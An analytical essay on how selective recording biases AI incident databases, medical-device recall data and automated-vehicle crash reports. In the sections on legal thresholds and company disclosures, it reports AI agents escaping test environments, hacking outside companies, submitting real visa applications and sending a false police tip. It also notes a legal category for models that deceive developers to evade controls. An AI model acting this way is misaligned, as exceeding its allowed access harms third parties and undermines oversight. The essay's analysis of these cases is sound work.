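| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Groups of news articles from a commercial service |
| Sorting | Human editors | Language models |
| Size | 1,597 incidents (27 July 2026) | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December 2026) |
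| Near misses | Count as incidents | Can count as hazards |
| Counting problem | Some entries combine many cases | Duplicates and articles about general trends |

By the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database's correspondence that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. Some also use keyword alerts or translation software to find cases in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what these people read and what strikes them as new or interesting.

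The early entries came from a more systematic search, but it also favoured publicised failures. According to the AI Incident Database, a research assistant took keywords from an existing set of links, searched Google and opened relevant results on the first three pages. Failures that had received little coverage would rarely have appeared there. The assistant left out cases that were hypothetical or academic or had caused no real harm, so severity also affected which cases were included.

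The OECD's monitor replaces most of this human judgement with software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. The monitor retrieves the groups with tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
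3. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
4. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the label.
5. A model writes a summary and fills in details such as severity and country from three articles, which it takes from the highest-ranked outlets.
6. Software compares the new entry with existing ones and merges those that appear to describe the same event.

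Between 10 and 30 groups a day become entries (the OECD gives both figures). The software can process far more news than 123 volunteers, but it can't recover failures that were filtered out earlier. If an article about rejected loans doesn't mention AI, it is unlikely to get an AI tag, and without the tag it never reaches the language models.

The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days. An article that appears later is likely to become a separate entry, although the final merging step may catch some of these. The press often returns to a serious failure months later, for example when a lawsuit begins, so one failure may be recorded several times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left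 one incident for 2024 and three for 2025.

Duplicates can change the direction of collider bias. The formula for the selection bias factor still works when the average number of entries per failure is used instead of the recording probability, and this average can exceed 1. In the earlier example, the recording probability was 20% for failures with either feature alone and 1% for failures with neither. The bias had to be downward, because removing it would have required an impossible 400% for failures with both. With duplicates, though, severe failures at famous companies could average four entries each, which would remove the bias. If they averaged ten, two unrelated features would have an odds ratio of 2.5 in the database.

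The two databases draw largely on the same news, so they share any bias that arose before a journalist published the story. If a pattern appears in both, that can rule out a mistake by the volunteers or the software, but not a bias in the press.

### Pairs of features at risk

The rule for the sign of collider bias suggests roughly which false associations to expect. Nobody has measured the recording probabilities, so the signs below are inferences from how the filters seem to work.

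| Pair of features | How they affect recording | Likely false association |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company and severe harm | Either can attract a reporter | Negative |
| Close monitoring and an outspoken victim | Either can bring the failure to light | Negative |
| Novelty and severe harm | Either can make a story worth printing | Negative |
| Regulated sector and severe harm | Rules may require a report only when both are present | Positive |
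| Obvious use of AI and English-language coverage | One helps attribution, the other helps capture | Little or none |

The last row depends on each feature affecting only one filter. If English-speaking journalists were also better at recognising AI failures, language would affect attribution too, and the association could return. The other rows could also change if a database drew on different sources. For example, a database built from court cases might contain many severe failures at well-known companies, because victims sue when the harm is serious and the company can pay.

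### Legal thresholds

The law can make companies disclose failures they would rather keep quiet. The main duties specific to AI, as they stand in December 2026, are narrow:

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | Tied to the rules for high-risk systems, mostly December 2027 |
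| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. The rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply to most systems from December 2027, and to AI built into products that have their own safety rules from August 2028. Article 73 will therefore produce few reports before December 2027.

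Both EU articles concern "serious incidents". These involve death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
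- a catastrophic risk becomes reality
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California, according to Fischer and Presta.

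Each of these thresholds is a recording rule that combines severity with other features. Such rules can distort the odds ratios between severity and those features, which a rule based on severity alone would leave unchanged. California, for example, requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and someone gets hurt, but not for every loss of control or every injury. Suppose loss of control did not affect the chance of injury, developers reported 80% of failures with both features, and 2% of all other failures became public. The odds ratio between loss of control and injury in the records would then be 40 instead of 1.

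The American laws also apply only to developers of frontier models. Most of these developers are well known, so the laws could push the association between fame and severity upward and partly offset the effect of the press. In the example where either feature was enough to attract attention, the odds ratio between fame and severity was 0.09. If a law required well-known companies to publish every severe failure, the odds ratio would rise to 0.25. That is still far from the correct value of 1 because the comparison groups would remain incomplete.

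The effect on public databases will be smaller, because the authorities don't have to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different bodies, none of which has to combine or release them. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from members of the public as well as developers, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. The office must then report to the legislature and the governor, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but adds that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

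No federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report when an AI system breaks out of its test environment. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a different kind of threshold. As Hoefer explains, it covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the controls on it, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. Severity here means how badly the controls failed, so developers who choose to follow the guidance could report many cases without visible harm.

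### What companies found when they searched

The Hugging Face case shows that a large attack can fall below a legal reporting threshold. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, but an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

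OpenAI reported the case to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the company had to report it. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout had clearly met the American definition by the end of November.

Other developers soon disclosed similar cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that, just over a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said systems it was testing had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone detecting it. Meta also disclosed a case. These failures happened before the Hugging Face case became public but were disclosed only afterward. A chart of them by date of disclosure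 would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026.

Finding such cases can take a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of a model reaching the open internet, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Few companies could search on that scale, and some don't keep the necessary logs. According to the article, a legal duty to report starts only when the company knows about the failure. A company that doesn't search therefore has less to report than one that searches carefully.

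Anthropic's own analysis of the cases, published in September, identified two recurring problems. The models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. These findings come from examining what the models did in each case, so they don't rely on a comparison with cases the search may have missed. But any estimate of how common the two problems are would depend on which cases the search could find.

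In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by models in testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, more than two months after they received the tip. Until Anthropic's discovery, neither the police nor Anthropic had identified the tip as an AI failure.

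The number of cases still missing is in dispute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its systems, though the number depends on what the complaint counts as a loss of control. In a September letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year.

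Without those totals, the disclosed cases can't show which developer's models break out most often, because companies that search their logs more carefully tend to have more to disclose.

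## Which published patterns in AI incident databases are open to this objection?

Selective recording is a problem for a published pattern when someone reads the pattern as evidence about causes and the factor in question may also affect which incidents are recorded. The pattern can still describe the records correctly, which is all that many researchers claim. MIT, which runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries, advises users to treat the tracker's patterns as indicative and to check them with further analysis. A pattern that meets both conditions may be biased but isn't necessarily, so anyone who raises the objection should be able to say how the factor would affect recording and what evidence would show that it does.

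### Companies with the most entries

The simplest published pattern is a ranking of companies. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted incidents by deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) across the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Tesla came first with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. OpenAI had 20 and Cruise had 12.

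Agarwal and Nene are concerned about the database's narrow base and don't claim that Tesla is the most dangerous company. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, so their interests can affect the counts. The most common sources were American and British news outlets. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied a later version with 962 incidents and found seven about ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire. They note that a small team of editors submitted many of the reports on police use of AI, which could explain the focus.

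The ranking accurately describes the database, but it doesn't measure danger because it doesn't account for how much each company's vehicles are used. Tesla has sold millions of cars and Cruise ran only hundreds of robotaxis, so counting incidents per vehicle would reverse their order.

Medical devices have stricter reporting rules. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients may report but don't have to, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 of these reports, from 2010 to 2023, to devices that use AI. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319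 of them and a blood glucose monitor for 275, or 63% together. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but by its own counts the four largest product types have only 82%.)

Babic and colleagues decline to call the two products unsafe, because nobody knows how much people used each device and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The only two deaths in the data give some support to the second explanation. Both were filed under the glucose monitor, and neither report contained any sign that the device was involved. A laxer manufacturer would not have filed such reports, so the two deaths would not have appeared in the data.

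Manufacturers differ in how well they report. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study that found some companies sent the FDA incomplete, inaccurate or late information, which left the agency's count at least 12,000 adverse events too low. We can't tell from this whether the makers of the microbe system and the glucose monitor are unusually careful. An inspector could find out by comparing the complaints each company received with the reports it filed. Until someone does, the cause of the concentration in the reports remains unknown.

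### Do listed companies fail more, or find more?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, had something that general incident databases lack, a list of all the devices that could have failed. They matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared with its records of recalls. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, some of them several times. The counts here follow from the percentages in the study:

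| | Companies listed on a stock exchange | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 505 (53.2%) | 445 (46.8%) |
| Recalls | 167 (91.8%) | 15 (8.2%) |
| Share of all recalled units | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Adjusted for clinical validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device as for an unlisted company's (interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early, but say this needs further study.

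But listed companies may also sell far more of each device. If they sold 98.7% of all the units in use, they would recall the same share of their units as everyone else. Heavy use also reveals more flaws. Suppose that a tenth of the devices in both groups have a flaw that appears once in 10,000 uses, and that companies recall a device as soon as the flaw appears. The flaw has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 uses and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Companies would then recall about 10% of the devices used 100,000 times and only 1% of those used 1,000 times. That gives an odds ratio of about 12, twice the one in the study, even though the two groups of devices are equally good.

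Large companies may also detect more defects because they can afford more staff to investigate complaints. They may also fear lawsuits from investors if they hide a defect. This is only a guess, and the reporting failures Kenner describes are a reason not to assume that large manufacturers report faithfully.

So the figures describe recalls accurately, but we don't yet know whether listed companies make worse devices. Sales figures would help most, because they would let us compare recalls per use. A test by severity, like the one Weidmann ran on African conflict data, would also help. If listed companies have more recalls mainly because they find more flaws, the excess should shrink for the most dangerous defects, which any company would struggle to miss. The most direct test would be to run a sample of devices from both groups on the same patient data and compare their errors.

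The study's other main result is less open to the objection. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (1.6 to 4.7), and skipping a clinical study would probably not make a company better at finding flaws later. Confounding is a bigger concern. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from much the same FDA list. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. A company can recall a scanner for an electrical fault that has nothing to do with AI. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have reported clinical validation, hardware could explain part of the odds ratio of 2.8, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it.

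Ren and colleagues found a similar gap before adjustment, with recalls for 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. In their full model, which adjusts for hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain. The model probably understates the difference because it also adjusts for safety problems reported after the device went on sale, and poor validation may lead to recalls through those problems. The effect of validation is therefore also undecided, but selective recording is not the main reason.

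Lee and colleagues also compared company type and clinical validation among the recalled devices alone, which is the kind of comparison that misled surgeons in Berkson's hospital. Clinical validation was missing for 40% of the recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% of those from established listed companies and 96.9% of those from smaller listed ones. The FDA publishes the full list of devices, so anyone can check whether the recalls created this pattern by working out the same shares for all 950. If validation is missing just as often for the smaller listed companies' devices that were not recalled, the pattern comes from a difference between the companies rather than from looking only at recalled devices.

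### Who causes harm with generative AI?

No such list exists for generative AI. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, by what went wrong and who was harmed. In 301 incidents, the problem was how someone used the system. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices of real people. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, contributed to only 56 incidents. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

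These are sound descriptions of the recorded incidents, but Li and colleagues also ask policymakers to prioritise non-technical remedies such as public education and disclosure. That advice depends on how common each problem is outside the databases. Malicious use outnumbers hallucination by 3.5 to 1 in the databases, but if a malicious use is more than 3.5 times as likely to be recorded as a harmful hallucination, then harmful hallucinations are actually more common.

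A gap of that size is easy to imagine. Li and colleagues say that the press may overreport sensational subjects such as deepfakes, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission may hide it. Someone who acts on a chatbot's false answer may never discover the mistake. But nobody has measured either recording probability, so the true order is unknown. A survey could ask a random sample of people how generative AI has harmed them, whether or not they told anyone at the time.

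The link between malicious use and harm to bystanders follows from the definitions, so it doesn't need a survey. Li and colleagues define malicious use as using AI to help harm others. Their coding rules also favour harm to bystanders. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the group affected, so harm to society would tend to displace harm to a single user.

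An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite pattern. The great majority of incidents harmed the person using the system, and most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative and older AI, and cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues that agrees with their findings. But that study also drew on public incident reports, so it may share the same bias.

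The difference may come from how the studies defined users rather than from recording. When Richards and colleagues tagged the 962 incidents in their version of the database, which also covered all kinds of AI, they found harm to users in only 35%. They put people who had no real choice about dealing with a system, such as job applicants, in a separate category. Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to sort their incidents, and may have defined users differently. Applying one set of definitions to generative and other incidents from the same years would show how much of the difference remains.

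Studies of causes have a similar limit. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC and attributed many to poor decisions by organisations and breaches of the law. Journalists and regulators can often see such causes from outside. The paper acknowledges that causes known only inside a company are under-represented, so its findings are weak evidence of how often, for example, mistakes in preparing data were to blame.

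### Which failures get a response?

Richards and colleagues set out to avoid this problem by comparing recorded incidents that had drawn a response with recorded incidents that had not, and they made no claim about failures in general. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found these tags on 48 of the 962 incidents. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 33% of those 48, compared with 45% of all the incidents. Many of the organisations that did both were big technology companies, so the companies best placed to answer for a failure seemed to acknowledge incidents less often.

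The difference could easily be due to chance, since the percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.6, with a rough 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.1. The tags are also broader than their name. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official, proactive statements by the organisation responsible. The others recorded indirect comments, such as quotes given to journalists, or the reactions of victims, parents, legislators and others.

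Selective recording could also have produced this pattern. A failure at a famous company makes the news even if the company stays silent. At an obscure company, reporters may learn of a failure through a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Recorded failures at obscure companies would then include an unusually large share with responses, and famous companies would look evasive by comparison.

Dates could show whether this happened. An analyst could count only responses that came after the first news report, since these can't have attracted the reporter. Some bias might remain, because severe failures both attract reporters and force companies to respond, but indirect selection like this usually causes less bias. The comparison is sound as a description of the database, which is how Richards and colleagues present it, but we don't yet know whether big companies really respond less often.

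### Does automation turn failures into harm?

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, approach the link between automation and harm from theory. They write the expected loss from a decision as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and level of automation) × expected severity of the harm

The middle term should rise with automation, because people have less chance to stop a mistake when a system acts alone. Srivastava and Sah predict that incident data will show this but have not tested the prediction.

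The paper's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of an error in its new software. The paper uses this loss, a high level of automation and an assumed maximum loss of $500 million to calculate that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. One disaster can't support that figure, because the case was chosen because the deployment failed, and a deployment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing would have produced the same loss when it failed.

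A second, invented example shows what a real test would need. Suppose two kinds of lender use AI to decide on loans. Each kind makes a million decisions, and 3% of them are wrong. At highly automated lenders, 85% of the wrong decisions take effect and cause harm, compared with 15% at lenders where people review the decisions. A database records 20% of the wrong decisions that cause harm and 1% of those that reviewers catch in time.

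| | High automation | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that caused harm | 25,500 | 4,500 |
| Failures caught in time | 4,500 | 25,500 |
| Share of failures that caused harm | 85% | 15% |
| Recorded failures that caused harm | 5,100 | 900 |
| Recorded failures caught in time | 45 | 255 |
| Share of recorded failures that caused harm | 99% | 78% |

Human review prevents most of the harm, but the database would show harm in nearly every case, with or without review. The cause is the same as in the register of fatal crashes, which omits drivers saved by seat belts. The odds ratio is still correct, at 32 both in reality and in the records, because automation doesn't affect recording in this example. In practice it probably does, since people more readily blame AI when nobody approved the decision.

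The mechanism is plausible, and for some systems it is close to obvious. But it is undecided how large the effect is and whether incident data can reveal it. Srivastava and Sah say a test would require at least 500 incidents, including at least 75 that involve little automation; expert ratings of the level of automation in each incident; and the number of deployments the incidents came from. They also want logs of the failures that people caught in time. Most AI incident databases don't have a field for the level of automation.

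### Are failures becoming rarer?

Insurers care about the trend as well as the level. Trout and colleagues divided an index of incidents by an index of use to see whether the most advanced AI systems are becoming more reliable. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on content and accounts they had acted against or reported. The use index combines numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index grew 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

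The true failure rate could have stayed the same only if failures in 2025 were a fifth as likely to enter the incident index as failures in 2023. According to Trout and colleagues, public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the second effect, which increases under-reporting, is much stronger. If they are right, the fall in the ratio exaggerates the gain in reliability. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and suicide, by contrast, the probability of recording an incident seemed to rise.

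To check their result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This rules out one odd series as the source of the decline, but not a bias that most of the series share. The fall was much smaller in the one comparison that used a single company's data for both incidents and use. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

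Recorded incidents grew much more slowly than use, but Trout and colleagues call the result directional, not definitive. It is still unclear whether the systems became more reliable. Reviewers could find out by checking a random sample of uses each year against the same criteria. The starting year also affects the trend. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in the AI Incident Database's reports in 2022 to limited data collection, so a trend starting that year would begin from a number that is too low.

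A before-and-after comparison of one product has the same weakness. The manufacturer of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, added AI to it in 2021. According to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events between the change and November 2025. The number of reports per year rose about tenfold.

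The AI may be at fault, but surgeons may also have used the system more often, or blamed it more readily once they knew it contained AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that FDA reports aren't meant to establish what caused an accident. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The reports also don't include the number of operations. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* lists the same gap among the limits of a similar analysis of heart devices. An analyst who had the yearly number of operations, and the reports from the same years on a rival system without AI, could tell whether the system had become more dangerous or was just used more often or watched more closely.

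### What selected records can establish

These doubts don't affect claims that a kind of failure exists, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it can happen. For example, Li and colleagues found a kind that earlier lists of harms had missed. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that their editors couldn't cope and closed their online submission portals. But a harm that is missing from the records can still be widespread. The databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking.

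Selected records can also show how a failure unfolds. Richards and colleagues trace a case at a New Jersey high school where fake nude images of students circulated. Parents wrote to each other and demanded a stronger response, the school promised to raise awareness, and the police investigated but recovered no images. For technical lessons, the quality of the record matters more than the number of cases. Richards and colleagues cite a study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk from a single fatal self-driving car crash. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published their findings. Few entries in the AI Incident Database are backed by a comparable investigation.

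Finally, a count of confirmed cases gives a lower bound on harm. Companies recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study, so at least 6% of those devices had a problem. That may be enough for a regulator who would act at 5%. An upper bound is harder to set because it requires assumptions about unreported cases.

Even a lower bound is valid only if each case counted is real, involves the system in question and appears only once. The two deaths filed under the glucose monitor don't meet these conditions, and neither do the injuries in operations with TruDi until someone establishes what the AI contributed. Lower bounds also don't give a ranking. If one company had at least 39 failures and another had at least 12, the second may still have had more.

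## What do crash reports on automated vehicles show?

Automated driving has better mandatory records than any other use of AI. Companies in the United States must report many crashes even if the press does not cover them, so the records miss fewer failures than databases built from news stories. But whether a company must report a crash depends on the type of system, the damage and what the company knows, so the number of reports is a poor guide to which vehicles are dangerous. Some recent studies deal with part of this problem by comparing only similar crashes, or by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven.

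### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order now applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators and covers two kinds of system. A *Level 2* driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road at all times. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. With either kind, a crash is reportable only if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

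NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these thresholds, which took effect in June 2025:

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | No report | Report within 5 days |
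| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A robotaxi that scrapes a parked car therefore enters the records, while a private car with driver assistance enters them only after a much more serious crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems, although carmakers have installed Level 2 systems in millions of vehicles. Level 2 crashes would look more severe in these reports even if both kinds of system crashed in the same way.

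Until an amendment in June 2025, companies had to report minor crashes involving automated driving systems regardless of which vehicle hit the other. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they can now leave out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits the automated one, the damage is below $1,000 and nothing worse happens. NHTSA wanted to exclude many of the crashes in which an automated vehicle was standing still. The amendment also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it usually requires only one company to report each crash.

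The new threshold makes sense for investigators looking for defects, but it breaks comparisons over time. Suppose there are 1,000 minor crashes between an automated vehicle and another car. The automated vehicle hits the other car in 200 and is hit in 800, and half the crashes in each group cause less than $1,000 of damage. Under the old rule, the automated vehicle did the hitting in 20% of the reported crashes. Under the new rule, the 400 low-damage crashes in which it was hit are no longer reported, so the share rises to 33% even though driving has not changed. The automated vehicle did the hitting in all the low-damage crashes that are still reported, which also creates a false association between low damage and bad driving.

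### How a company learns of a crash

A company has to report a crash only after it receives notice of it. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including signals from the vehicle, customer complaints, media reports, insurance claims and lawsuits. The company must report an alleged crash even if it has not checked the facts.

Robotaxi operators usually know about their crashes, because their vehicles carry many sensors and send data back. Private cars vary much more in the data they collect and send. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a Level 2 crash unless the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data (*telematics*) may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on other people to tell it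 about them.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose two manufacturers' cars are equally safe and have driven equally far. Each manufacturer has 1,000 reportable crashes, 100 of them with serious injuries. One receives a signal from its cars after 95% of crashes. The other learns of 80% of its crashes with serious injuries, because police and lawyers get involved, but only 20% of the rest.

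| | Cars send a signal | Manufacturer relies on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports of serious injuries | 95 | 80 |
| Other reports | 855 | 180 |
| All reports | 950 | 260 |
| Share with serious injuries | 10% | 31% |

The manufacturer with connected cars has 3.7 times as many reports. Its crashes also look milder, with an odds ratio of 0.25 between connected cars and serious injury, but neither difference comes from the cars themselves.

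The reports state how the company first heard of each crash, but that doesn't solve the problem. If a signal arrives within seconds, the report lists it as the source even if the police would have called the next day. Comparing only fatal crashes would help more, since few manufacturers would fail to hear of a death, although they might still not know whether the system was on.

NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Several commenters asked for changes to the order in 2026, but NHTSA kept it as it was and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The order is meant to give early warning of defects. The agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and may reconsider the requested changes then.

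### Features that occur together in the reports

Some researchers look for causes in these reports without any mileage. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, analysed 2,380 reports from 2021 to July 2024. They used software to sort the reports into four clusters of similar crashes, and then searched each cluster for features that tend to occur together. Their measure of how strongly two features A and B go together is called *lift*:

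lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means the features are independent. The search produced 9,165 rules with a lift of at least 1.2, and Palit and colleagues interpreted the ten strongest in each cluster.

Several of these rules describe how the reports came about. In one cluster, 88% of the reports that began with a signal from the car concerned a Tesla whose air bags had deployed, and this rule has a lift of 3.08. Tesla's cars send data, and a deployed air bag makes a crash reportable, so the rule would appear even if Teslas were no more likely than other cars to crash hard enough to set off an air bag. The rule with the highest lift, 13.26, links the robotaxi company Zoox with Toyota, which shows what cars Zoox was driving but not why they crashed.

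According to Palit and colleagues, air bags deployed in most of the Level 2 crashes, while the automated driving systems mostly crashed at low speed without an air bag deploying. The reporting thresholds could explain this difference. A deployed air bag is one of the few things that make a Level 2 crash reportable, but companies had to report crashes of automated driving systems with far less damage. The difference would therefore appear in the reports even if both kinds of vehicle had the same crashes.

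Some of the interpretations also claim more than the rules support. Palit and colleagues write that most of Honda's Level 2 crashes led to moderate injuries, but the rule behind this claim is that Honda filed 90% of the cluster's reports of moderate injuries. The rule's lift of 2.56 implies that Honda filed about 35% of all reports in the cluster (0.90 / 2.56). Honda's reports of moderate injuries made up 8% of the cluster, so only about 23% of Honda's reports involved moderate injuries (0.08 / 0.35).

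Palit and colleagues also suggest that 40% of the automated vehicles in one cluster had stopped before the crash because they had trouble recognising their surroundings. But cars in a city also stop at red lights, and many of the vehicles in this cluster had damage at the rear. A crash in which a human driver ran into a waiting robotaxi would produce the same record. They list missing values and confidential descriptions among the study's limitations, but not selective reporting. Their rules may suggest things to investigate, but the rules are poor evidence about what makes automated vehicles crash.

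### Automated crashes compared with human ones

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected records of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation and, for comparison, 35,113 crashes of human drivers from California's traffic records. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,099 involved automated driving systems and 1,001 involved Level 2 systems.

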